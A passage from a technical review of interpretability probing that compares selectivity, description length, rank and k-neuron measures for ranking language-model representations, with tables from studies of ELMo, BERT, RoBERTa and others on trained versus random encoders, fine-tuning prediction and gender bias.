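At low bit counts, though, the comparison is unfair to the MLP because the mask's count excludes the classification head. Cao and colleagues emphasise that masks reach high accuracy on tagging and parsing with only 72 bits, while the MLP becomes much less accurate at around 20,000 bits. But for tagging, the uncounted head is a linear probe with 768 weights per tag. If a mask keeps every matrix, the head's inputs are BERT's ordinary vectors.

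A rank-1 MLP reduces each vector to one number, then normalises its hidden layer, which removes the number's size and leaves only its sign. The head therefore receives one of two vectors, so it can predict at most two tags. The head alone would take zero bits under this accounting and would probably do much better, but Cao and colleagues do not report its accuracy.

The bit count also doesn't reflect the strength of the pruning penalty. Cao and colleagues tried four strengths on the trained model and on a version with trained word embeddings but a random encoder. At the three weaker strengths, the trained model leads by 4 to 6 points on tagging and 14 to 20 on named entities. At the strongest, the random encoder leads by 86.10 to 84.86 on tagging and 57.56 to 50.67 on named entities. The order of the two models reverses even though every mask has 55,296 entries, which makes all the probes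 equally complex by this measure. A code adapted to sparse masks would distinguish the probes. For example, it needs only 0.47 bits per entry if a tenth of the entries are zero.

### Limiting a probe to *k* neurons

Limiting a probe to *k* inputs also removes the effect of width. Gurnee and colleagues train linear probes on at most *k* neurons in one layer, with *k* from 256 down to 1. A layer has 2,048 neurons in the smallest Pythia model and 16,384 in the largest. An unrestricted probe for a yes-or-no property therefore has eight times as many weights on the largest model, but a probe on 256 neurons has 256 weights on both.

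Counting bits restores a small part of the difference, because the code must also specify which neurons the probe uses. Specifying one neuron takes 11 bits in the smallest model and 14 in the largest. Specifying a set of 256 takes about 1,110 bits in the smallest and about 1,900 in the largest. The larger model also has more neurons, so it is more likely to contain a good one.

Across more than 100 properties, larger models need fewer neurons on average, but the order of the models depends on the property. Programming languages and facts about people become easier to read from a few neurons as models grow. Model size makes little difference for part of speech, and for some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models need the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one neuron for capital letters with several that respond to abbreviations,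 constants in code and shouting in all caps. A probe limited to one neuron would then do worse on the large model, even though that model represents the property in more detail.

Unlike rank, this count depends on the coordinates of the vectors. Rotating a layer can spread a property from one neuron over all of them without changing what an unrestricted linear probe can predict. In a test on compound words such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found that the best single neurons predicted better than the best random combinations of neurons, so the original coordinates have some meaning in these layers.

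The number of inputs and the evidence can also rank models differently. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) compared multilingual BERT with fastText on grammatical properties in 36 languages. Its probe fits a Gaussian to the vectors for each value of a property, such as past and present tense, and can then use any subset of the dimensions without retraining. On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions were enough for a reasonable result, and fewer were almost always enough for fastText.

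Counting dimensions therefore puts fastText first nearly everywhere. Immer and colleagues built their word-level tasks from the same setup. Ranking by the evidence gives the same order on tense, but puts BERT first on grammatical case in every language except Turkish. Needing few dimensions shows that the information is concentrated, but fastText may still contain less of it than BERT.

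## Do the measures agree that trained models beat random ones?

Accuracy, selectivity and codelength nearly always rank a trained network above an untrained one. In 22 published comparisons between a layer of ELMo and an untrained counterpart, the trained layer has higher accuracy in 21. It has higher selectivity in all 8 comparisons that report it, a shorter online code in all 14 that report codelength, and a shorter variational code in 13 of those 14. But the gap in accuracy can be tiny when the probe is powerful and trained on many labelled examples, which is one reason researchers began to measure probe complexity.

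### Fewer labels separate trained and untrained encoders

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word, trained on four tasks: language modelling, translation into German, skip-thought (predicting the neighbouring sentences) and autoencoding (reproducing the input). Their baseline was an LSTM with random weights. They then trained an MLP with 1,000 hidden units to tag the Penn Treebank, using all, 10 percent or 1 percent of the labelled sentences. The table gives percent accuracy at layer 1.

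| Encoder | All labels | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, most training data | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Best autoencoder | 93.1 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Lookup table of each word's usual tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

The language model leads the untrained LSTM by 3 points with all the labels and by 20 points with 1 percent of them. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network mixes each word with its neighbours but preserves the words' identities, so a probe with enough labels can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Probes on the untrained encoders did this better than probes on any trained one.

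The amount of labelled data also changes the order of some encoders. Zhang and Bowman tested 28 trained encoders, counting each combination of task, architecture and amount of training text separately. At layer 1, 11 of them score below the untrained LSTM with all the labels, and the same 11 do with 10 percent of the labels, but only one does with 1 percent. The 11 consist of all eight autoencoders and three of the eight skip-thought models, so training on the wrong task, or on too little text, can leave a network worse for tagging than random weights.

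The ranking of the untrained LSTM's layers also changes with the number of labels. Layer 1 beats the embedding layer by 3.5 points with all the labels, but trails it by about 5 points with 1 percent of them. Mixing in context therefore helps only once the probe has enough labels to learn how to interpret the mixtures.

### Selectivity penalises the untrained encoder's memory for words

Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline, Proj0, runs ELMo's trained word embeddings through a random LSTM. The table compares Proj0 with ELMo's layer 2. The control accuracies were calculated from the published accuracy and selectivity.

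| Task and probe | Accuracy, Proj0 and layer 2 | Control, Proj0 and layer 2 | Selectivity, Proj0 and layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 96.3, 96.6 | 75.7, 65.2 | 20.6, 31.4 |
| Part of speech, MLP | 97.1, 97.0 | 95.5, 88.2 | 1.6, 8.8 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 79.9, 84.5 | 84.2, 78.3 | −4.3, 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, MLP | 86.5, 89.5 | 95.5, 88.1 | −9.0, 1.4 |

An MLP probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately on Proj0 than on ELMo's layer 2, but it is far more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang point out that accuracy alone might suggest that layer 2 encodes nothing about part of speech. They argue that probes on layer 2 can't rely on word identity the way probes on Proj0 can, so the layer 2 probes must use something that ELMo learned.

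The numbers support this only in part. Layer 2's lead of 7.2 points in selectivity comes entirely from the control task. It confirms Zhang and Bowman's finding that words are easier to identify after random mixing, but doesn't show that tags are easier to predict from layer 2. The MLP on layer 2 still gets 88 percent of the arbitrary control tags right, so it could use word identity for most tokens. The argument is stronger for the linear probe, which gets only 65 percent of them right, but that probe's tagging accuracy is already higher on layer 2 than on Proj0.

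For dependency edges, accuracy separates Proj0 from both ELMo layers by 3 to 10 points. The puzzling tie is therefore specific to tagging.

### Codelength agrees with accuracy in almost every case

On seven tasks, Voita and Titov compared trained ELMo with their random encoder, which keeps ELMo's trained embedding layer. Each cell below gives the result for layer 1 of the trained model, then the result for the random encoder, with codelengths in kbits.

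The last column shows what percentage of the benefit of context remains without training. For part of speech, the variational code is 483 kbits at the embedding layer, 273 with the random encoder and 209 with trained layer 1. The random encoder therefore saves 210 kbits, or 77 percent of the 274 that the trained layer saves.

| Task | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code | Random encoder's share of the saving (variational, online) |
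|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8, 95.7 | 209, 273 | 192, 294 | 77%, 62% |
| Constituents | 86.4, 77.6 | 603, 877 | 570, 1,081 | 53%, 12% |
| Dependency labels | 94.0, 90.3 | 80, 103 | 74, 106 | 71%, 68% |
| Named entities | 95.0, 93.5 | 27, 34 | 27, 35 | 46%, 38% |
| Semantic roles | 91.9, 84.4 | 228, 306 | 212, 365 | 57%, 9% |
| Coreference | 92.9, 90.7 | 50.3, 54.5 | 51, 65 | 41%, none |
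| Relations | 75.2, 69.1 | 8.0, 9.7 | 8.8, 11.8 | 51%, 58% |

Accuracy favours the trained model on every task here, at both layers 1 and 2, although Voita and Titov say it does not do so substantially and present codelength as a remedy. The 2.1-point gap in tagging looks small only because both accuracies are high. The random encoder's error rate is nearly double the trained layer's (4.3 against 2.2 percent), while its variational code is 31 percent longer and its online code 53 percent longer.

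The one reversal is on coreference at layer 2, where the variational code is longer for the trained model (56.8 kbits) than for the random one (54.3 kbits). The online code is shorter for the trained model (55 against 65 kbits). Poor training of the variational probe is a likely cause. On the trained layer, the variational probe is about two points less accurate than the ordinary probe (90.3 against 92.2 percent), but on the random encoder the two are equally accurate.

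The two codes also disagree about whether random context is better than none. On coreference, the random encoder has a shorter variational code than the embedding layer but a longer online code (65 kbits against 60). How much training appears to matter also depends heavily on the code. For semantic roles, the random encoder achieves more than half of the trained layer's saving under the variational code but less than a tenth under the online code.

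The number of weights left after pruning ranks the representations in a similar order to codelength. On the three tasks that label a single phrase, the probe on the trained layer keeps fewer weights than the probe on the random encoder in five of six comparisons. The exception is constituents at layer 2, where the trained layer's probe keeps about 82,000 weights and the random encoder's keeps about 76,000, even though the trained layer's variational code is 18 percent shorter.

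### Do memorable test items explain the puzzle?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute the similar accuracies to the datasets. They studied 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe labels one or two phrases given only their vectors. Many test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can memorize their labels. The share of repeated items ranges from 3 percent for relation classification to 98 percent for one of the tagging datasets.

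Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained linear probes and MLPs on the top layers of BERT and RoBERTa and of randomly initialised copies, then removed the memorable items from the test sets. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random encoders lost a larger share of their accuracy than the trained ones, and in eight of those the loss was more than twice as large. They conclude that trained and random encoders differ clearly once these items are removed, even with simple probes scored by accuracy.

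They report the accuracy after filtering and the percentage drop, from which one can calculate the accuracy before filtering.

| Dataset and probe | Trained BERT, before and after | Random BERT, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank tagging, linear | 96.8, 83.3 | 66.0, 24.8 |
| Penn Treebank tagging, MLP | 97.1, 84.3 | 82.9, 48.8 |
| OntoNotes named entities, MLP | 89.3, 84.6 | 59.7, 38.5 |
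| Penn Treebank dependency edges, linear | 68.9, 64.5 | 66.3, 63.1 |

Random BERT was already far behind in tagging before any test items were removed. The experiment therefore can't show that memorable items caused the near tie between ELMo and an untrained LSTM, because no such tie occurs with these encoders. The tie may be absent partly because random BERT has no trained weights, whereas Hewitt and Liang's and Voita and Titov's baselines kept ELMo's trained word embeddings. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Bowman's LSTM had no trained weights either.

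Filtering does not reliably separate encoders that start out close. On Penn Treebank dependency edges, where the probe decides whether two words are linked, filtering shrinks the linear probe's gap between trained and random BERT from 2.6 points to 1.3. Trained RoBERTa leads random RoBERTa by 2.5 points before filtering but trails it by 0.3 afterwards.

It is also unclear what the filter removes. Ray Choudhury and Kalra define an item as memorable if it appears in the training data with only one label, and they put 97.1 percent of Penn Treebank test words in this group. They also report that a probe could classify 42.0 percent of test words correctly from the frequencies of each word's training labels. These figures conflict, because the second should be at least 97.1 percent if it includes words with one label and can be at most 2.9 percent if it excludes them. Presumably the filter removes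 every word that occurred in training with the correct tag, even if it also occurred with others.

On that reading, about 1,600 of 56,684 test words remain, nearly all of them new words or familiar words with a new tag. To tag a new word, a probe needs context or a resemblance to known words, and random weights do little to place similar words near each other. The filtered test therefore mainly measures how well a probe generalises to new words. That is useful to know, but the filtering changes the task as well as removing a bias. Trained word vectors without any context might also do well on the filtered test.

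### Is description length unnecessary?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that description-length probes are not inherently better at comparing encoders. They did not calculate any codelengths. Their argument uses a standard approximation in which the total code is the bits for the labels under the best-fitting probe plus a cost for the probe of about

$$\frac{p}{2}\log_2 n$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of labels. Both numbers are the same for a trained encoder and a random one of the same width. On a large dataset, they reason, the codes can then differ only in how well the probes fit, which ordinary probes already measure.

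The approximation doesn't describe actual codes well. For a linear probe on ELMo with 45 tags and 950,028 words, it gives about 458 kbits for the probe alone. Voita and Titov's variational code for layer 1 takes 85 kbits in total, with a much larger probe. The formula also implies that the probe's description is equally long for real and control tags, since $p$ and $n$ are the same for both, but Voita and Titov found that it is several times longer for the control tags.

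The missing part appears in Immer and colleagues' Laplace approximation, in which each direction in the space of weights costs $\tfrac12\log_2\big((\lambda_i+\delta)/\delta\big)$ bits, depending on its sharpness $\lambda_i$ and the penalty strength $\delta$. If $\lambda_i$ grows in proportion to the data, as $n c_i$, then for large $n$ the total is approximately

$$\frac{p}{2}\log_2 n + \frac12\sum_i \log_2\frac{c_i}{\delta}$$

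Ray Choudhury and Kalra keep only the first term, which cancels when a researcher compares two encoders. The second term depends on the representation, so the probe's measured complexity can differ between encoders even when $p$ and $n$ are the same.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra's practical conclusion is still partly right. On a large enough dataset, a difference in fit outweighs the second term, just as it outweighs the choice of prior. This matches Voita and Titov's results, in which accuracy and the online code agree on all 14 comparisons. The argument is weaker when two encoders fit almost equally well or when the dataset is small, as with the one of the 17 that has 4,925 training examples. Ray Choudhury and Kalra themselves warn against reading their paper as a general criticism of description-length probes.

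### Untrained and simple baselines for newer models

Recent studies of large language models still use untrained copies as a control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for interpretable features in the raw dimensions of three models, then repeats the search on randomly initialised copies. The scores are based on AUC, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Model | Trained | Random | Difference |
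|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 0.165 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0.160 |

Every trained model beats its random copy, but subtracting the random score moves Qwen ahead of Mistral. The paper attributes the high scores of random models to similarities between input embeddings that remain after random processing, and suggests that Mistral's smaller vocabulary strengthens this effect. Ranking trained models by their improvement over random instead of their raw scores can therefore change their order, much as subtracting control accuracy does. The random-model control uses one seed per model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

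*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deals with that uncertainty by training probes on 100 random reinitialisations of BERT. On sentiment analysis, probes on every pretrained layer do much better than guessing, but no layer differs significantly from the random networks. In another experiment, only the middle layers differ significantly. Sentiment often depends on individual words, which could explain why random networks do so well. When accuracy doesn't separate pretrained networks from random ones, a complexity measure still might, as a smaller training set did for Zhang and Bowman's encoders.

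*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trains probes on DeepSeek-R1's internal vectors to predict its final answer to multiple-choice questions. A probe that uses attention to combine many tokens reaches 88.0 percent accuracy, against 31.9 percent for a linear probe. After training on random labels, the attention probe does no better than chance, and the paper concludes from this that the probe reads out information and does not perform extra computation. But no probe can learn the right answers from random labels, however much it can compute. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would be a better test.

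Simple text statistics are another useful baseline because they sometimes outperform probes on a trained model. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* compares probes on Glot500, a multilingual model, with two classifiers that use TF-IDF word frequencies. The task is to tell yes-or-no questions from other questions in seven languages. The Glot500 probes have the highest accuracy in six of them. But in Arabic, which often marks yes-or-no questions with a particle, the best TF-IDF classifier reaches 97.4 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for Glot500.

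Accuracy and selectivity disagree in one of the 14 comparisons between Glot500 and a TF-IDF classifier. In Finnish, Glot500 is more accurate (94.5 percent against 87.2) but slightly less selective (0.89 against 0.91). Selectivity here is the improvement over control accuracy divided by control accuracy, so the figures imply control accuracies of 50 percent for Glot500 and 46 percent for the TF-IDF classifier. Both should be close to 50 percent, because the labels are shuffled and the two kinds of question are equally common. The TF-IDF classifier's higher selectivity therefore comes from its unusually low control accuracy and is probably noise.

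### Does agreement validate the measures?

Ranking trained networks above random ones is weak evidence for these measures, because researchers partly designed or tuned them to do so. Hewitt and Liang tried smaller training sets because Zhang and Bowman had used them to separate trained from untrained encoders. Voita and Titov begin their case for codelength by noting that earlier researchers had to restrict the data or the probe to see this difference.

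Voita and Titov use a related contrast, between real and random labels, to decide whether a measure is correct. At ELMo's embedding layer, accuracy is higher on the control tags than on the real ones in eight of their ten probe settings, and they call these results wrong. But given enough labels, control tags are easier to predict from this layer because it contains no context. Codelength is longer for the control tags because it also includes the bits needed to learn thousands of arbitrary tags.

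The contrast between trained and random models is also too coarse to show which measure to trust for closer comparisons. In tagging, selectivity and codelength both rank untrained encoders below ELMo's two contextual layers, but rank those two layers in opposite orders. Even measures that give the same full ranking can give different relative distances. In Voita and Titov's tagging results on seven tasks, the variational code gives 209 kbits for layer 1, 252 for layer 2 and 273 for the random encoder, so layer 2 is closer to the random encoder than to layer 1. The online code gives 192, 216 and 294, which puts layer 2 much closer to layer 1.

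A fairer test would include properties for which the untrained network should rank first. Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoders preserve neighbouring words better than any trained one, so a measure that ranked a trained encoder first on that task would need explaining. Researchers could also test small differences whose direction they know. For example, adding random noise to a trained layer can only remove information, so a good measure should rank noisier copies of the layer lower. The noise can be weak enough that the copies differ as little as neighbouring layers do.

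## Which ordering predicts how a model behaves?

The best-known studies comparing probe scores with model behaviour don't show which complexity measure predicts behaviour best. A study can settle a disagreement between two measures only if it tests both against the same behaviour, and most of these studies used only one measure. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) compared two, but both are areas under a loss curve, and each predicted behaviour better for some of the models.

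Two measures make different predictions only about the pairs they order differently. In Pareto Probing, rank and nuclear norm ordered three of 78 pairs differently, so only those three pairs could be used to choose between them by an outside criterion. Even a criterion unrelated to both measures would agree with the same measure on all three pairs a quarter of the time.

### Performance after fine-tuning

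Fine-tuning usually gives one score per model, so it can help choose between measures that rank models differently but not between measures that rank layers differently.

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, asked whether probe accuracies predict a model's performance after fine-tuning on six tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding. They started with five models, including RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet. To get a larger sample, they trained four of these on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500 to 6,000 steps, producing 20 more models damaged to different degrees. They then probed all 12 layers of each of the 25 models for seven sentence properties, such as tense and parse tree depth.

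Each model therefore has 84 probe accuracies. Zhu and colleagues used linear regression on some of these to predict fine-tuned performance, and compared the error with that of a regression on the same number of random features. The three most predictive accuracies reduced the error by 42 to 81 percent, depending on the task. But Zhu and colleagues chose those three separately for each task, from 95,284 possible combinations. With only 25 models, the same search over random features would also find some that predict well by chance, but they did not run that search for the baseline.

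Using all 12 layers from one probing task avoids the search and lowers the error by 38 to 43 percent on average, compared with a baseline that fits 12 random features and a constant to about 20 models at a time. This baseline overfits so badly that, if the scores are roughly normally distributed, always guessing the average score would also lower the error by about 40 percent.

By that standard, the probes help on some tasks but not on others. For detecting duplicate questions, every probing task reduces the error by more than 50 percent. But RoBERTa and its damaged versions score above 0.90 on this task and most other models score around 0.80, so a regression could do well just by separating the RoBERTa models from the rest. For RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another, no probing task reduces the error by more than 31 percent.

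Zhu and colleagues tried to rule out that probe accuracies reveal a model's family by predicting the family from three of these accuracies. Their best result was 8 percent correct, while always answering "RoBERTa" would give 24 percent. A result so far below this baseline more likely reflects how they split the data than an absence of differences between families.

The study compares seven types of probe but validates only their accuracy, without correcting for complexity. An MLP with 20 hidden units reduced the error by 69.5 percent on average, compared with 66.0 percent for logistic regression and 67.2 percent for whichever probe was most accurate. The most accurate probe is therefore not always the most useful, but these gaps, from 25 related models, are too small to rank the types of probe. A regression can also give an accuracy a negative weight, so a good prediction doesn't mean that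 models with higher probe accuracy do better after fine-tuning.

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) applied both ordinary probing and codelength to versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. On both measures, most of the improvement comes within the first 100 million words, so comparing them with fine-tuning results would do little to show which better predicts a model's behavior. The codelength of the probe itself, however, is generally lowest for the model with no pretraining, because the probe can barely learn the task. Ranking models by that quantity would put the untrained model first, and fine-tuning results would very probably contradict that order.

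### Which features a fine-tuned model relies on

Many training sets contain a shortcut. Suppose a model learns to recognise grammatical sentences, and in all the grammatical examples the noun just before the verb is singular. The model could learn that verbs agree with their subjects, or only that a singular noun just before the verb suggests the sentence is grammatical. "The friends of the lawyer sings" distinguishes these two rules, because it is ungrammatical but contains the shortcut.

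Lovering and colleagues built 20 such pairs, each with a target feature and a shortcut, from three areas of English grammar. They fine-tuned five models on each pair, starting with 2,000 sentences and adding sentences that had the shortcut but not the target feature. The added sentences made up 0 to 50 percent of the data. For each pair, they recorded the lowest percentage at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99.

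They expected a model to need less of this evidence if the target feature was easy to extract compared with the shortcut. They measured this relative ease by dividing the shortcut's online codelength by the target feature's, then correlated the ratio with the required rate. In an appendix, they repeated the analysis with the area under the validation-loss curve. The table gives the Spearman correlations, where values closer to −1 mean better prediction.

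| Model | Codelength ratio | Validation-loss area ratio |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| LSTM with GloVe vectors | −0.58 | 0.02 |

Codelength predicts better for three models and the validation-loss area for two. The gap is largest for the LSTM, which learned only 11 of the 20 target features even without a competing shortcut. For BERT, a rough 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from −0.93 to −0.58 with codelength and from −0.85 to −0.26 with the area. These correlations alone don't establish that either measure is better. A paired test on the 20 feature pairs would be more sensitive.

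BERT and T5 both reach over 99 percent accuracy when they learn the target features in isolation, so accuracy hardly distinguishes the 20 pairs. Codelength varies more across the pairs, and its differences predict which features the models later rely on. This is good evidence that measuring how quickly a model learns a feature provides information beyond how well it can learn it.

Lovering and colleagues measured codelength by training the whole network to detect each feature, which is nearly the same procedure as the fine-tuning they wanted to predict. Codelength from a probe on frozen vectors might predict the results of fine-tuning less well.

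The codelength of the target feature alone was also a poor predictor, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.48. Behavior depended on how it compared with the shortcut's codelength. If one model encodes agreement in fewer bits than another but encodes the shortcut in far fewer, it ranks higher on agreement yet may rely on agreement less. Ranking models by codelength for a single property leaves out this comparison.

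*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned with rewards instead of labels also favour the more extractable features. This extends the finding to another kind of training but doesn't help choose between measures.

### Codelength and gender bias

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, compared codelength with a model's gender bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies, using the original training data or a version altered by scrubbing, subsampling or oversampling. Scrubbing removes first names and gendered words. Subsampling drops examples, and oversampling repeats them, until each occupation has equal numbers of men and women. They trained ten models on each version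 of the data.

They then trained a linear probe to predict gender from each model's vectors and measured compression with an online code. One of their bias metrics is the gap between the shares of women and men whose occupation the model predicts correctly, summed over all occupations. They calculated it for each fine-tuned model and again after retraining only the final classification layer on the original data.

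| Training data | Compression of gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Original | 4.12 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Before retraining, compression and bias put two of the six pairs in opposite orders (Kendall's tau of 0.33). After retraining, the two orders are identical. Across the individual models, the share of variation in bias that compression explains ($R^2$) rises from 0.05 to 0.45. Eight of the nine bias metrics correlate more strongly with compression after retraining. Orgad and colleagues conclude that subsampling mostly changed the classification layer, so the model's vectors still contained gender information that a new layer could use.

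In another experiment, they kept pretrained RoBERTa frozen and trained only a classifier on top. Subsampling the training data reduced the bias from 3.09 to 1.62. The vectors were the same in both cases, so no probe measure or other score calculated from them alone could have predicted the difference.

The correlations are much higher on their other task, coreference, where $R^2$ is between 0.78 and 0.84 for seven of ten metrics before retraining. But this mostly reflects a difference between two groups of models. Two of the four training sets include copies of the sentences with the genders swapped. Models trained on these have compressions of about 1.5 and low bias, while the others have compressions of about 2.0 and high bias. Any measure that separated the two groups would correlate strongly with bias, so this result is weaker evidence than a correlation across 40 models would usually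 be. When Orgad and colleagues repeated the occupation experiment with DeBERTa, another language model, no metric had an $R^2$ above 0.25.

This study also validates only one probe measure, compression. It tests compression against CEAT, which needs no probe and compares the distances between vectors for male or female names and vectors for words about careers or family. Compression predicted bias better on nearly every metric. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because they measured compression on the same dataset as bias, and CEAT on a different one. They did not test whether probe accuracy or selectivity predicts bias as well as compression does.

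High compression does not by itself mean a model is biased. Gender compression was 5.61 for a randomly initialised RoBERTa and 4.12 for the model fine-tuned on the original biographies. Fine-tuning may remove details that the task doesn't need, while a random network retains traces of words such as *she*.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used codelength to study two shortcuts in language-understanding datasets, word overlap between sentences and the presence of negation. Training methods meant to stop models from relying on these shortcuts made the shortcuts easier to extract. So even if extractability before fine-tuning predicts which features a model will learn to use, extractability afterwards may not measure which ones it does use.

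### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained an MLP probe to predict tense from the encoders' vectors. For one encoder, the probe's accuracy was 82.8 percent when the encoder had trained on the past-tense data and 82.9 percent when it had trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

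They made 12 such comparisons, with four encoders and three properties. Accuracy was higher after ordinary training in ten of them, but the average lead was only 0.8 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. In a separate comparison on the full training data, replacing those vectors with random ones at the start reduced the same encoder's tense accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 percent.

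Ravichander and colleagues measured only accuracy. Codelength might have shown that tense becomes harder to extract when the task doesn't need it, even though a probe with enough labels can still find it. Selectivity is less likely to have helped, because the words that carry the property in the probe's test sentences don't appear in its training sentences.

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to remove it and see what changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with six properties in BERT's final layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions it used from the vectors, and repeated these steps until a new classifier did hardly better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT's output layer still predicted the right word. With unaltered vectors, it did so 94 percent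 of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
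| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the output layer doesn't need, since removing this information slightly improves BERT's word prediction when the word is visible in the input. But when the word is hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowers it by 1.5 points.

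Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance to the model. They print the Spearman correlation as 8.5, apparently a percentage, and recalculating it from the table gives a value close to zero. But the result depends on how one scores the probe. For named entities, always guessing the most common label is already 86 percent accurate, so a probe accuracy of 93.5 percent is only a small improvement. If we subtract the most common label's share from each probe's accuracy, the correlation between the resulting scores and the loss in word accuracy is 0.77.

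The number of directions removed correlates perfectly with the loss, but this doesn't establish rank as the better measure, because removing more directions damages the vectors whatever those directions contain, and each round removes as many directions as the property has labels. When the effect is measured as the difference between the two kinds of removal, its correlation is 0.64 with the number of directions, 0.58 with plain accuracy and 0.52 with accuracy above the most common label. With six properties, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these figures are too weak to rank the measures.

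Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and measured the effect on BERT's final word predictions. When BERT could see the word, a linear probe predicted coarse part-of-speech tags with more than 80 percent accuracy at every layer, but removing the tags did the most damage at layer 11, where word prediction fell 41 points further than in the control. When the word was hidden, the tags mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could decode them accurately only in the last layers. Ranking layers by probe accuracy is therefore a poor way to predict where BERT uses part of speech. Elazar and colleagues did not calculate selectivity or codelength for these layers, so it is unclear whether either would predict this better.

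### Why the criteria favour different measures

The design of an intervention can favour one measure of complexity. Suppose two layers both distinguish five tags, and the rest of the network relies equally on this distinction in each. In layer A, the tags lie at five points along one line, while in layer B they are spread over four perpendicular directions so that all five are the same distance apart. Removing one direction can make all five tags identical in layer A but can merge at most two in layer B. The distinction would therefore appear to matter more in layer A, the layer that low-rank probes also favour.

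Removing the property completely has the opposite bias. It deletes one direction from layer A and four from layer B, along with anything else those directions encode. This would probably damage layer B more, even though the network uses the tags equally in both layers. Deleting random directions as a control only partly corrects for this, because a property's directions may contain more useful information than random ones.

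Fine-tuning with few labels favours representations from which a model learns quickly, so the ranking it produces should agree with codelength or sample complexity measured at a similar dataset size. In the earlier parity example, accuracy and codelength rank the representations differently at 30 labels. Which ranking is right follows by construction from the criterion, since accuracy measures performance on new examples after training on all 30 labels, while codelength measures the total loss as the labels arrive one at a time.

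Fine-tuning also changes the representation, which can make a property stored in nonlinear form usable by the final layer. A linear probe on the original vectors would underrate such a model, but an MLP might not. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the classification layer, however, they trained a linear classifier on frozen vectors, which is also how their linear probe works. That similarity may be one reason compression predicted bias better after retraining.

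None of these criteria is designed to favour selectivity. A test on words that never occur in the fine-tuning data might favour it, because a classifier can't reuse a memorised label for a new word. But similar words often have similar vectors, so a layer that makes words easy to identify could still do well on such a test.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses codelength to measure how easily an MLP can predict a language model's answer behaviour from a set of features. The behaviour provides the labels, and the MLP first trains on 10 percent of the data. This use of codelength does not test whether it ranks layers or models better than another measure does.

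A researcher choosing between selectivity and codelength would have to calculate both on the same layers, find pairs of layers that the two measures rank in opposite orders, and then intervene on the property in each layer. ELMo's layers 1 and 2 are one such pair for part-of-speech tagging. A sign test would need at least six independent pairs, all favouring the same measure, to reach significance at the 5 percent level. Neighbouring layers of one model are not independent, so the pairs would have to come from several models.

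## Do the disagreements undermine complexity-controlled probing as a measurement?

The disagreements undermine any ranking of representations without a stated criterion. They don't invalidate every score, because conflicting scores often measure different properties. Some conflicts are evidence against a score's validity, and measurement theory helps identify them. Psychologists developed this theory to check measures of things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence.

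### Convergent and discriminant validity

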